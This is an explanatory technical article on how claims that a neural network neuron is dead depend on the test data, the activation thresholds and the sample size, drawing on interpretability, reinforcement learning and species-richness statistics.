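# How the verdict that a neuron is dead depends on the data used to test it

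## What does it mean to say that a neuron is dead?

A dead neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that outputs zero for every input to the network. The term comes up mostly with networks built on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. People who train, compress or study networks routinely look for dead neurons by running the network on a collection of inputs and listing the neurons that output zero throughout. A good deal of confusion about dead neurons arises because the collection is always finite, while the word "dead" suggests that no input would ever get a response.

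### What a neuron computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, whose hidden units are the neurons.

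A neuron starts from the vector x that reaches the block. It multiplies each entry of x by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The number z is the pre-activation. The neuron then applies its activation function, which for ReLU is

a = max(0, z)

The activation a equals the pre-activation if that is positive and zero otherwise. The block then multiplies a by another of the neuron's weight vectors, v, and adds the product to the residual stream.

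Because of this last multiplication, a silent neuron has no effect. Whether z is −0.1 or −50, the output a is zero, a × v is a list of zeros, and the residual stream leaves the block as it would without the neuron. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, likewise describe an active neuron as adding its row of the block's second weight matrix to the stream and an inactive one as making no update. A ReLU neuron "fires" when its output is above zero. Smoother functions such as SiLU, which many recent models use, seldom output exactly zero, so anyone testing those models has to choose a threshold for silence.

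Many newer models also use a gated block, which gives each neuron two sets of input weights. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) write the neuron's output as the product of two factors. One is a weighted sum of x, and the other, the gate, is a second weighted sum passed through the activation function. If that function is ReLU, the gate is zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and the neuron's output is then zero whatever the other factor is. The ungated factor can be negative, so the output can be too. The gate, rather than the sign of the output, therefore shows whether such a neuron is on.

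The word "dead" makes most sense in the context of training. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the model's error. ReLU is flat below zero, so when a neuron is silent on an input, small changes to its weights don't affect the error on that input. Little can therefore reactivate a neuron that is silent on all the training data. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of inactive neurons in image classifiers jumped early in training, and only a small share recovered later.

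Some dead neurons recover during training because the layers below keep learning and change the vector the neuron receives. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, call a neuron tentatively dead if such changes could revive it and permanently dead if they could not. After training, the weights are fixed, so only a different network input can make a silent neuron fire.

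### Three claims under one word

In a trained network, let t be an input text that ends with the token of interest, and let a(t) be the output of one ReLU neuron at that token. "The neuron is dead" can mean any of the following.

Dead on a sample S, where S is a finite set of inputs that somebody has actually run through the network:

for every t in S, a(t) = 0

Dead on a distribution P, where P is a source that produces inputs with certain probabilities, such as the training data:

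Pr[a(t) > 0] = 0, for t drawn from P

Dead on all inputs, where X is the set of everything the model can accept:

for every t in X, a(t) = 0

We can check only the claim about a sample directly from recorded activations. The claim about a distribution also covers texts that nobody has drawn yet, and the claim about all inputs covers texts that people may never write. Testing every input is impossible, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 2,048 of them accepts roughly 10^9,623 different full-length texts.

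A neuron that is dead on all inputs is also dead on any distribution over them, since no input makes it fire. A neuron that is dead on a distribution P is also dead on any sample drawn from P. Texts are discrete, so each text that can appear in the sample has positive probability, and if one of them made the neuron fire, its firing probability on P would be positive rather than zero. (For continuous inputs, the neuron is dead on the sample with probability one.) The neuron may not be dead on a sample from a different distribution. For example, a neuron that is dead on English web text can fire on computer code.

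Neither implication holds in reverse. A neuron that fires on one text in a billion probably won't fire on any text in a sample of a thousand, but it is alive on the distribution. And a neuron that is dead on the distribution may still fire on a string of tokens that the source never produces but that any user could type.

"All inputs" also needs defining, because a neuron deep in the network receives vectors, not text. Kutomanov (2026) explains in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* that the vectors on which a ReLU neuron fires form an open half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary whose position depends on w and b. Unless the weights are all zero, this half-space is never empty, so if every conceivable vector counted as an input, practically no neuron could be dead. A neuron with non-zero weights is dead on all inputs only when something prevents the vectors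 in its half-space from reaching it.

### A neuron with two inputs

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −3, so its pre-activation is z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3. Somebody tests it on the first five inputs below.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activation z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | −5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −6 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | −2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is dead on those five inputs, but it fires on the sixth, which has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The sample already had one input with x₁ = 2 and another with x₂ = 0, but none with both, and this neuron fires only on something like that combination.

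Whether the neuron is also dead on a distribution depends on where the inputs come from. Suppose a source produces (2, 0) once in a thousand draws on average and otherwise one of the other five inputs. The neuron then fires with probability 0.001, so it is alive on this distribution, but a sample of five draws will miss (2, 0) about 99.5% of the time. If the source never produces (2, 0), the neuron is dead on the distribution, though it still fires if someone feeds in (2, 0) by hand.

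If the same neuron sits behind a layer that can only output vectors of length 1 or less, the largest value 2x₁ − x₂ can take is √5, the length of the weight vector, or about 2.24. The pre-activation can never rise above −0.76, so the neuron is dead on all inputs. If the layer can output every vector up to length 2, then (2, 0) is possible again and the neuron is alive. The weights and bias are the same in all of these cases.

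### What published definitions ask for

Theoretical papers usually define death over all inputs. *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes dead neurons as ones that "only output 0 for any input". *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) counts a neuron as dead if its dead set, the half-space on which it outputs 0, contains the network's whole input domain. Shin and Karniadakis consider only inputs in a ball of fixed radius, and they count a neuron as dead if its output there is constant, even if the constant isn't 0. By that standard a neuron with zero weights and a bias of 2 is dead, although it always outputs 2, so definitions can disagree even when each requires its condition to hold for every input.

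Such strong definitions are workable here partly because the networks being studied still have random weights. If a neuron's N inputs come from an earlier ReLU, none of them is negative, so the neuron cannot fire on any input if all N of its weights and its bias are negative. Lu and colleagues put the chance of this at 2^−(N+1) when the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, which is one in eight for N = 2. This argument is of little use for a trained transformer, where a neuron may receive thousands of numbers of either sign.

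People who measure trained networks define a dead neuron relative to a sample of inputs, and some say so explicitly. Kutomanov calls a neuron "dead on X_S" if it fires on no input in the sample X_S. According to Kutomanov, a high proportion of such neurons (the example given is more than 10–40%) may mean that training went wrong or that the sample does not represent the data. The count alone is not enough to determine which. *Aurora* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer (the procedure that updates weights in training), also defines a neuron as dead only "with respect to a dataset".

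Dufort-Labbé and colleagues define a neuron as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set. In practice they tested neurons on 512 training examples, or 2,048 for the large image collection ImageNet, and found this sufficient for tracking dead neurons in their experiments. That may well be enough for their purpose, but 512 examples are a much smaller sample than the whole training set, which is itself finite.

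The dependence on data is clearest in work that tries to explain what individual neurons do. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 existing studies into one framework, where an explanation's score depends on the network, the text of the explanation and a probing dataset D, the inputs on which the neuron's activations are recorded. Common choices for D include the model's training or validation data and specially labelled datasets. In one of the paper's illustrations, D has six animal pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and a "pets" neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. If D had only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, the same neuron would be dead on D. Its explanation also couldn't be scored by correlation, one of the measures that passed the paper's sanity checks, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the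 neuron's activations, which would be zero.

No choice of D is neutral. Kutomanov points out that real data show how a neuron behaves on the inputs that matter for a task but can leave out whole regions of the input space, while randomly generated points cover more of the space but may not resemble any input the network will ever receive.

### Dead features are not dead neurons

Researchers also use "dead" for units in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, and its units are called features or latents. Like a neuron, a feature is called dead if it never activates on the test data, but it belongs to the tool used to study the model, so deleting it leaves the model unchanged. Some papers still call silent features "dead neurons", including *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse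 Autoencoders* (2026) and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026). The second paper counts a feature as dead if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries.

### Why the difference matters

The pruning method of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues removes dead neurons every 1,000 training steps by default, which gives them no chance to revive. Removing a neuron from a finished network changes nothing if the neuron is dead on all inputs, but if it is dead only on the 512 examples in the test, removing it changes the network's output on any input that would have made it fire. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that, with the Adam optimizer, final accuracy barely differed whether or not they deleted neurons during training. This is good evidence that the method is safe for average accuracy, though a neuron that matters for one image in ten thousand could hardly change that average.

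Researchers also count dead units to measure waste. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats silent features as lost capacity and cites an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. This inference is less certain for neurons. Voita and colleagues found many silent neurons in the OPT family of language models. They allow that these neurons may never be able to fire, or may correspond to patterns so rare that a large and varied collection of text did not contain them. A neuron that corresponds to a rare pattern is not wasted, because it is still useful when that pattern appears.

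The third habit is to leave silent neurons out when interpreting a network. Kutomanov reasonably excludes them before comparing two networks, because a row of zeros carries no information on that sample. The two-input neuron above has the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 on its first five inputs, and a neuron whose weights and bias were all zero would have the same row. Skipping the all-zero neuron loses nothing, because it cannot fire on any input, but skipping the two-input neuron leaves out part of what the network does at (2, 0).

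## How weak must a neuron's response be to count as silence?

For a ReLU neuron, zero is the natural threshold for silence, because when the pre-activation z is negative, the neuron has no effect and its weights get no update from that input. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0.000001 contributes almost nothing, but its weights still get an update.

Many language models use smoother functions that have no such boundary. The two most common are GELU, which multiplies z by the probability Φ(z) that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU, also known as Swish:

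GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = −1, GELU gives about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. At z = −5, they give about −0.0000014 and −0.033. Both shrink towards zero as z falls further, but apart from rounding they equal zero only at z = 0, a value that z almost never takes exactly in a real neuron.

One could keep the ReLU rule and count only positive outputs as firing, since GELU and SiLU are positive exactly when z is. But a SiLU neuron would then count as silent at z = −1 and as firing at z = 0.1, where it outputs 0.05, although it changes the residual stream about five times as much at z = −1. If we ignore the sign and count any non-zero output, practically every neuron fires on every token. So every count of dead GELU or SiLU neurons depends on a chosen cutoff.

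The cutoff can also apply to the slope of the activation function, which determines how much a neuron can learn from an input. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) counts a unit as saturated if the magnitude of its slope is less than 0.001. ReLU meets this condition at every negative z. Apart from a narrow range around the lowest point of each curve, GELU meets it only below about −3.8 and SiLU only below about −9. At z = −5, then, a GELU neuron is saturated but a SiLU neuron isn't. A cutoff of 0.0001 would move the SiLU boundary to about −11.6, and the function gives no reason to prefer either cutoff.

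A gated neuron's output is the product of a gate and a second factor, so researchers must also choose whether to apply the cutoff to the gate or to the size of the output. With a SiLU gate, a gate value of −0.2 and a second factor of 6 give an output of −1.2, while a gate value of 4 and a second factor of 0.001 give 0.004. If the cutoff applies to the gate, only the second case counts as firing. If it applies to the size of the output, probably only the first does.

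### The rules in use

Suppose we record a neuron's pre-activations z₁, …, zₙ and outputs a₁, …, aₙ on n tokens. Each common rule for deciding whether the neuron is dead reduces these values to one number and compares it with a cutoff.

**Any output above zero.** The neuron is alive if

max(a₁, …, aₙ) > 0

This is the "dead on a sample" test for ReLU, which Kutomanov also uses. A neuron counts as alive if it fires on even one token.

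**Maximum output above a cutoff.** The neuron is alive if

max(|a₁|, …, |aₙ|) > ε

for some small ε. This version also works for GELU and SiLU, and one strong response is still enough.

**Mean output above a cutoff.** The neuron is alive if

(a₁ + … + aₙ) / n > c

Here a strong response on a few tokens can make up for silence elsewhere, but only if it is strong enough.

**Firing on at least a given share of inputs.** The neuron is alive if

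(number of tokens with zⱼ > 0) / n ≥ p

The left-hand side is the firing rate. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) uses the same quantity, except that it counts z ≥ 0 as active. This hardly ever matters, but a neuron whose weights and bias are all zero has z = 0 on every input, so its firing rate is 100% by that paper's formula and 0% by the one above.

Robine and colleagues also examine neurons that fire on most or all inputs. A ReLU neuron that fires on every input outputs its weighted sum unchanged, so its threshold no longer separates anything. In one of their tests, an image classifier learned a long series of two-class tasks, and a method that resets quiet neurons removed nearly all the neurons that never fired. Many of the rest then fired on 75–95% of inputs, which a count of dead neurons would not show, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies.

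**Mean output relative to the layer.** This is the "dormant" score, which Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for agents that learn by trial and error, mostly on Atari video games. If m is the mean size of a neuron's output and M is the average of m over all neurons in its layer, the score is

s = m / M

and the neuron is τ-dormant if s ≤ τ. With τ = 0, a ReLU neuron is dormant only if it never fires on the data, and Sokar and colleagues used this strict version to show that the share of dormant neurons grew during training. For their remedy, which gives dormant neurons new random input weights, they usually set τ = 0.1 because it worked better than 0 or 0.025.

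The paper also says that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but by its formula they average 1. The difference matters when choosing τ. Under the formula, τ = 0.1 means a tenth of the layer's average output. If the scores in a layer of 64 neurons summed to 1 instead, an average neuron would score about 0.016 and would count as dormant at both τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.1.

Later work has also used the word "dormant" with other rules. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues for its measure but compares each activation with a fixed cutoff, for example 0.00001, without first dividing by the layer's average. Its formula also doesn't specify how to combine a neuron's activations on different inputs, so either a mean or a maximum would fit.

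### A rare, strong neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron is tested on 100,000 tokens and outputs 8 on 100 of them and zero on the other 99.9%. A second neuron in the same layer outputs 0.004 on every token. The mean output, averaged over the layer's neurons, is 0.2.

| The neuron is alive if … | Rare, strong neuron | Constant, faint neuron |
|---|---|---|
| any output is above zero | 100 tokens: alive | 100,000 tokens: alive |
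| its maximum output is above 0.1 | 8: alive | 0.004: dead |
| its mean output is above 0.01 | 0.008: dead | 0.004: dead |
| it fires on at least 1% of tokens | 0.1%: dead | 100%: alive |
| its dormant score is above 0.025 | 0.04: alive | 0.02: dormant |
| its dormant score is above 0.1 | 0.04: dormant | 0.02: dormant |

The strong neuron is dead or dormant under three of the six rules, even though on 100 tokens it may be among the most active neurons in its layer. If it output 12 instead of 8, its mean would be 0.012 and it would pass the 0.01 cutoff, but no increase in output would get it past the 1% rule. Its dormant score also depends on the layer's average. If that average rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and the neuron's own behaviour stayed the same, its score would fall to 0.016 and it would be dormant at both cutoffs.

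Another problem with fixed cutoffs on a ReLU neuron's output is that the output's size is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. But it would raise a mean output of 0.008 to 0.08, so a neuron that counted as dead under the 0.01 rule would count as live. Its firing rate would stay the same. Robine and colleagues describe a measure called contribution utility that avoids this problem by multiplying the size of the output by the sizes of the neuron's output weights.

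The rules also differ in purpose. Sokar and colleagues wanted to recycle neurons that contribute little, and they expected neurons with low activations to matter less than those with high activations. Average activation is a reasonable way to choose which neurons to reset, but it isn't a good guide to whether a neuron can fire at all. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) argues that the cutoff should instead be proportional to each neuron's own firing rate, so that the test depends on how long the neuron has been silent.

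### Two rules on the same networks

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, compared rules for counting live units in small agents that play Atari games. The agents' early layers kept their random starting weights, and Norton counted the live units among the 64 ReLU units in the next layer. Under the "0.01 rule", a unit is alive if its average output over a saved set of game screens is above 0.01. Under the "1 percent rule", it is alive if it fires on at least 1% of the screens. Norton points out that a unit can be dead by either rule and still respond to a few screens.

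The two rules gave the same count in 48 of 54 runs on the game Breakout. The six exceptions were the only runs in which Norton had subtracted the average screen from every input, and their counts differed by up to 10 units. In Pong, with the same subtraction, 59 to 63 units counted as alive under the 1 percent rule but only 38 to 53 under the 0.01 rule, so some units evidently fired fairly often but too weakly to pass the 0.01 rule. Matching counts don't prove that the rules picked out the same units.

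Changing the cutoff can also reverse a comparison between two layers of one network. Under the 0.01 rule, the first trained layer of the Breakout agents lost a median of 75% of its units and the second lost 27%. The first layer also lost more under 12 of the 15 rules that Norton tried. But with cutoffs on the average output, the result was mixed at 0.1, and the second layer lost more at 0.3 and 1.0.

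Screens from an agent's own games also gave higher counts than screens recorded during random play. Norton therefore warns against comparing counts made with different rules or on different screens, and recommends reporting the rule, the inputs and the point in training alongside any count. The networks are small and most settings were run only once, but this hardly weakens the warning, because one clear reversal is enough to show that the choice of rule can change the answer.

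Norton also tested whether the units counted as live were the ones an agent uses. In this "silencing check", Norton set the outputs of some units in a trained agent to zero and let it play again. If the count is right, silencing the live units should lower the score to a level fixed in advance, and silencing the dead ones should leave it about the same. The check passed in the first Breakout experiments and only just passed in Space Invaders. It failed in three experiments: one setting of a Breakout follow-up, an older experiment in which the early layers were also trained, and an experiment on the width of the layer. Norton did not run it on the Pong agents, which had the largest change in live units, so we know how many of their units passed the rule but not whether the agents used those units.

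### What deleting a neuron can show

Researchers often support the claim that a neuron is dead by deleting it and showing that nothing changes. If a ReLU neuron never fires on the probe dataset, deleting it cannot change the network's results there, because its output is already zero. Unchanged accuracy on the probe dataset is therefore no evidence about other inputs, and only testing on other data can show that the neuron was wrongly called dead.

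Deleting a neuron is more informative when the rule allows some firing. The rare, strong neuron in the table is dead by the 1 percent rule, and deleting it changes the model's output on 100 of the 100,000 tokens. If the deletion raised the prediction error by 2 on each of those tokens, the average error over all the tokens would rise by only 0.002, so the error on those 100 tokens is a better measure of the damage.

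On fresh data, recording the neuron's activations is a more sensitive test than deleting the neuron, because it detects any firing, whether or not that firing affects the result. Deletion adds an estimate of how much the firing matters.

Sokar and colleagues removed every neuron they found dormant while training an agent, and its game performance did not suffer. The agent kept meeting new screens, so the test was not limited to a fixed sample. They took the result as further evidence that dormant neurons stay dormant. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a few of the deleted neurons might otherwise have revived without affecting the score much, and the remaining neurons kept training and could have taken over the deleted neurons' function. Norton's check avoids the second problem because the agents had finished training, but it only covers the screens that come up in those games.

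### Gradients instead of outputs

Some recent work judges a neuron mainly by its gradient instead of its output. A gradient measures how much a small change in some quantity would change the model's error. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the form of the dormant score but replaces the size of the neuron's output with the size of its gradient. A neuron is inactive if its average gradient size is no more than τ times the layer's average.

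They argue that a neuron's output shows what it expresses now, while its gradient shows whether it can still learn, and that the two diverge in modern networks. When the activation function isn't ReLU, a near-zero output doesn't necessarily mean the neuron is inactive. Normalisation rescales values across a whole layer, which hides what individual neurons do. In networks with several branches, a value measured after the branches merge doesn't show what each neuron contributed. In their tests on simulated robots, resets based on the dormant score affected many neurons with large gradients. Deleting the neurons picked out by the gradient rule during training reduced performance only slightly, but this comparison covers one task with four runs. The experiments did not include large transformers.

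For plain ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues prove that a neuron with a dormant score of exactly zero also has a gradient score of zero. The reasoning is short. For one input, with L standing for the error and x for the vector the neuron receives,

gradient for input weight wᵢ = (∂L/∂a) · [z > 0] · xᵢ

where [z > 0] is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. If the neuron never fires, this is zero on every input. The converse fails, because a neuron can fire strongly and still have no gradient, for example if its output weights are all zero. It also matters which gradient one takes. The paper's formula is written with the gradient for the neuron's output a, which is the factor ∂L/∂a, and this can be large for a silent neuron. The proof uses the gradient for the pre-activation, which can't.

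He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count a neuron as silent only if its output and its gradient are both zero, on the grounds that a neuron with zero output may still be learning. As the formula above shows, a ReLU neuron's input weights get no gradient from inputs on which the neuron outputs zero. With some other activation functions, they can. For example, a SiLU neuron outputs zero at z = 0, but its slope there is 0.5.

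In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) tried the combined test on simulated drones that share one network with ReLU layers of 32 neurons. In one layer, about 45% of neurons were dormant but only about 17% had negligible gradients, so they concluded that resetting on output alone would destroy neurons that are still learning. But the gap depends heavily on the cutoffs. They set τ to 0.5 for outputs and 0.08 for gradients, so "dormant" here includes neurons that fire regularly at just under half the layer's average. Resetting only the neurons that met both conditions improved the drones' performance by 24.9% over the same training method without resets. This is good evidence for using the combined test to choose which neurons to reset during training, but it has much less bearing on a finished language model, whose weights no longer change.

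Qiu and colleagues also applied the output rule separately to each of the three drones' observations, using the same weights and cutoff for all three. In the layers that choose the drones' actions, between 5% and 18% of neurons, or roughly two to six out of 32, were dormant on one drone's observations but not on another's.

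## How many tokens must pass before silence means anything?

If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on all N tokens tested, it may still fire on other text of the same kind, but the upper bound on how often it fires falls as N grows.

### The 3/N bound

Let p be the neuron's firing rate on the source of the tokens, and treat the tokens as independent draws for now. Each token leaves the neuron silent with probability 1 − p, so

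Pr[silent on all N tokens] = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation is very close when p is small. A neuron that fires on one token in a million stays silent through a million tokens 37% of the time and through 3 million tokens 5% of the time.

To get a bound, we run the calculation backwards and ask which firing rate would give a 5% chance of the silence we saw. Setting e^(−pN) = 0.05 gives pN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

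p ≈ 3/N

If a neuron stays silent on n independently sampled tokens, the 95% upper confidence limit on its firing rate is about 3/n. A neuron with a higher rate would have fired at least once with a probability of more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it, for example, when no patient in a drug trial has a bad reaction.

| Tokens without a firing | 95% upper bound on the firing rate | Firings at that rate over a trillion tokens |
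|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300,000 |
| 20 million | 1.5 in 10 million | 150,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3,000 |

The middle row corresponds to the amount of text on which Voita and colleagues tested the OPT models. A neuron that fired at the rate given by that bound throughout a training run of a trillion tokens would have fired 150,000 times, and training could have adjusted its weights each time. So a neuron can be silent on 20 million tokens and still have learned something from the training data. Its true rate may also be zero, since the bound is only an upper limit. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tokens.

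The 95% also applies to one neuron chosen in advance, whereas researchers usually test a whole model and then look at whichever neurons were silent. If 100,000 neurons all fired at exactly 3/N, about 5,000 of them would be silent on the sample. For a bound that holds for all m neurons at once with 95% confidence, m · e^(−pN) has to be at most 0.05, which gives

p ≈ ln(20m)/N

With 100,000 neurons this is 14.5/N, so the bound after 20 million tokens is about 7 in 10 million instead of 1.5.

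### Documents count for more than tokens

Tokens are not independent draws, because they come in documents and a document tends to stay on one subject. A neuron that responds to chess notation may fire fifty times in an article about a chess match and never in the thousand articles around it. If it was silent on the first half of a cookery article, its silence on the second half adds very little evidence that it is dead.

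For a neuron like this, the number of documents is a better measure of sample size. Twenty million tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens are only 20,000 documents. If the neuron fired in none of them, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/20,000 on the share of documents that trigger it. A trillion tokens would make a billion such documents, and a neuron at this bound would fire in 150,000 of them. At fifty firings per document, that is 7.5 million firings, fifty times the figure in the table.

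If a neuron fires on an average of k tokens in each document that triggers it, the bound on its token firing rate is 3k/N, which reduces to the simple bound when k = 1.

Documents come in clusters too. If the 20,000 documents came from 500 websites, and only one kind of website contained the trigger, the sample would show only that fewer than about 3 websites in 500 are of that kind. Anyone who reports a silent neuron should therefore give the number of documents and where they came from, as well as the number of tokens. For the same number of tokens, short extracts from many documents usually test a neuron better than long extracts from a few, although they miss neurons that need a long context. None of these bounds apply to text from a source that was not in the sample.

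### How many live neurons are still unseen

The 3/N bound applies to each neuron separately. It doesn't show whether neurons with very low firing rates are common in a model, so it can't show whether a particular silent neuron is likely to be one. The neurons that did fire give some evidence about this. If hundreds of them fired in only one document each, the silent neurons probably include some with similarly low rates.

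Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a limited number of traps, and the most useful figures are the numbers of species they caught only once or twice. *Inventory statistics meet big data* distinguishes abundance data, which record how many individuals of each species were found, from incidence data, which record only whether a species was present in each sampling unit. Abundance data can always be converted to incidence data, but generally not the other way round. For neurons, firings per token correspond to abundance data, and documents with at least one firing correspond to incidence data. Incidence data are the better choice because firings cluster within documents.

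Suppose we run 20,000 documents through a model. Of its neurons, 400 fire in exactly one document, 250 fire in exactly two, and 1,000 never fire. (These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published such an estimate for real neurons.)

The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, predicts how many new neurons the next document will reveal. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, adapted it to the case where one observation can show many things at once, as one genome shows many genetic variants or one document sets off many neurons. The reasoning is as follows. A neuron that fires in a share p of documents fires in exactly one of n documents with probability

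n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1)

and it stays silent in all n and then fires in the next one with probability

p · (1 − p)^n

For any neuron, the probability that it is silent in the first n documents and fires in the next one is almost exactly the probability that it fires in just one of the first n, divided by n. Summed over all neurons, the expected number that fire for the first time in the next document is about Q₁/n, where Q₁ is the number that have fired in exactly one document so far. If 400 neurons have fired in exactly one of 20,000 documents, this is 400/20,000 = 0.02, or one new neuron for every fifty documents. The estimate is easy to check, since another 1,000 documents should reveal slightly fewer than 20 new neurons.

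Ayed and colleagues also prove that their estimator's average error shrinks as fast as any estimator's could. Their guarantee is too loose to help here because it depends on how many features a typical observation shows. If 10,000 neurons fire in a typical document, it allows an error of about 1 new neuron per document, which is fifty times the estimate. Their model also assumes that features appear independently, whereas neurons often fire together. The estimate is still right on average, but their confidence intervals may be too narrow.

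The Chao1 estimator goes further and puts a number on the species that remain unseen. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives the formula as

unseen ≥ f₁² / (2 f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species that turned up exactly once and exactly twice. Ecologists call the version for incidence data Chao2, and *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) uses it as a lower bound in the same way. The only difference that matters here is that f₁ and f₂ become Q₁ and Q₂, the numbers of neurons that fired in one document and in two. The example gives

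400² / (2 × 250) = 320

so at least about 320 of the 1,000 silent neurons can fire on this source. A corrected formula in the same review, which also works when nothing turned up exactly twice, gives 318.

The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare neurons fire equally often. If each is expected to fire in λ documents, the numbers that fire in zero, one and two documents are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so Q₂/Q₁ = λ/2. Here λ is 1.25, so 400/1.25 = 320 neurons fire in no document. If the rates vary, the true number is higher, because neurons with very low rates add to the silent group but hardly at all to Q₁ or Q₂.

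That is why the estimate is only a lower bound. *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species* makes the same point about tropical wasps, for which even the best methods can't give an accurate total when many rare species remain undetected. The other 680 silent neurons may include some that fire in one document in a billion, and the counts from 20,000 documents give no evidence of them. Unlike the ecologists, we know how many neurons the model has, so an estimate of 320 unseen neurons when only 100 were silent would show that something was wrong with the assumptions.

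Software testers have borrowed these methods. *STADS* (2018) treats each new program behaviour that a test reveals as a new species, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that when a long series of tests has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose one. A neuron that has never fired is much like an error that has never appeared. But the Good-Turing bound is weak for a single neuron because it covers all the silent neurons together. In the example it is 2% per document, while the rule of three gives 0.015%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to keep sampling.

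### A formula in which the dead share depends on N

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a formula for how many SAE features, rather than neurons, should be silent on a sample of a given size. It applies before training, when the features' weights are still random. They wanted to explain why the same SAE design left almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on the protein structure model AlphaFold3.

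They trace the difference to entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant on every input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets +10 from it every time and always fires, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

To measure this, let μ be the vector of the entries' averages over many tokens and σ the vector of their standard deviations. Then

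γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A large γ means that the constant part of the activations is large compared with the part that varies. Simon and colleagues first rescale each token's vector, because otherwise differences in overall size between tokens would inflate σ.

The derivation starts by splitting a feature's pre-activation into two parts. Before training the biases are zero, so for a feature with weight vector w,

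z = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, and the second part, the signal, varies. Since w is a random vector of length 1 with d entries, the shift is roughly normal across features, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. The signal is roughly normal across inputs, with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d.

A feature with a negative shift fires only if the signal is large enough on some input to overcome it. Simon and colleagues set the cutoff at the shift for which one rescue is expected in N inputs. The largest signal in N draws is then about C standard deviations, where

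C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (A feature exactly at this cutoff still has a 37% chance of silence, by the same formula as before.) The feature counts as dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shift cancels √d and gives

share of features dead = Φ(−C/γ)

Since C grows with N, the predicted share falls as the sample gets larger. Simon and colleagues use N = 100,000, which gives C = 4.26. The table also applies their formula to other sample sizes.

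| Sample size N | C | Dead share, γ = 2 | Dead share, γ = 5 | Dead share, γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 6% | 27% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 1.6% | 20% | 42% |
| 10 million | 5.20 | 0.5% | 15% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 6.00 | 0.1% | 12% | 38% |

With γ = 5, a quarter of the features that are dead on 100,000 inputs turn out to be alive if we test 10 million. If the signal is normal, the share of dead features goes to zero as the number of inputs N grows, however large γ is, because a normal variable has no maximum. So under this formula, a feature can be dead on a finite sample but not on the whole distribution.

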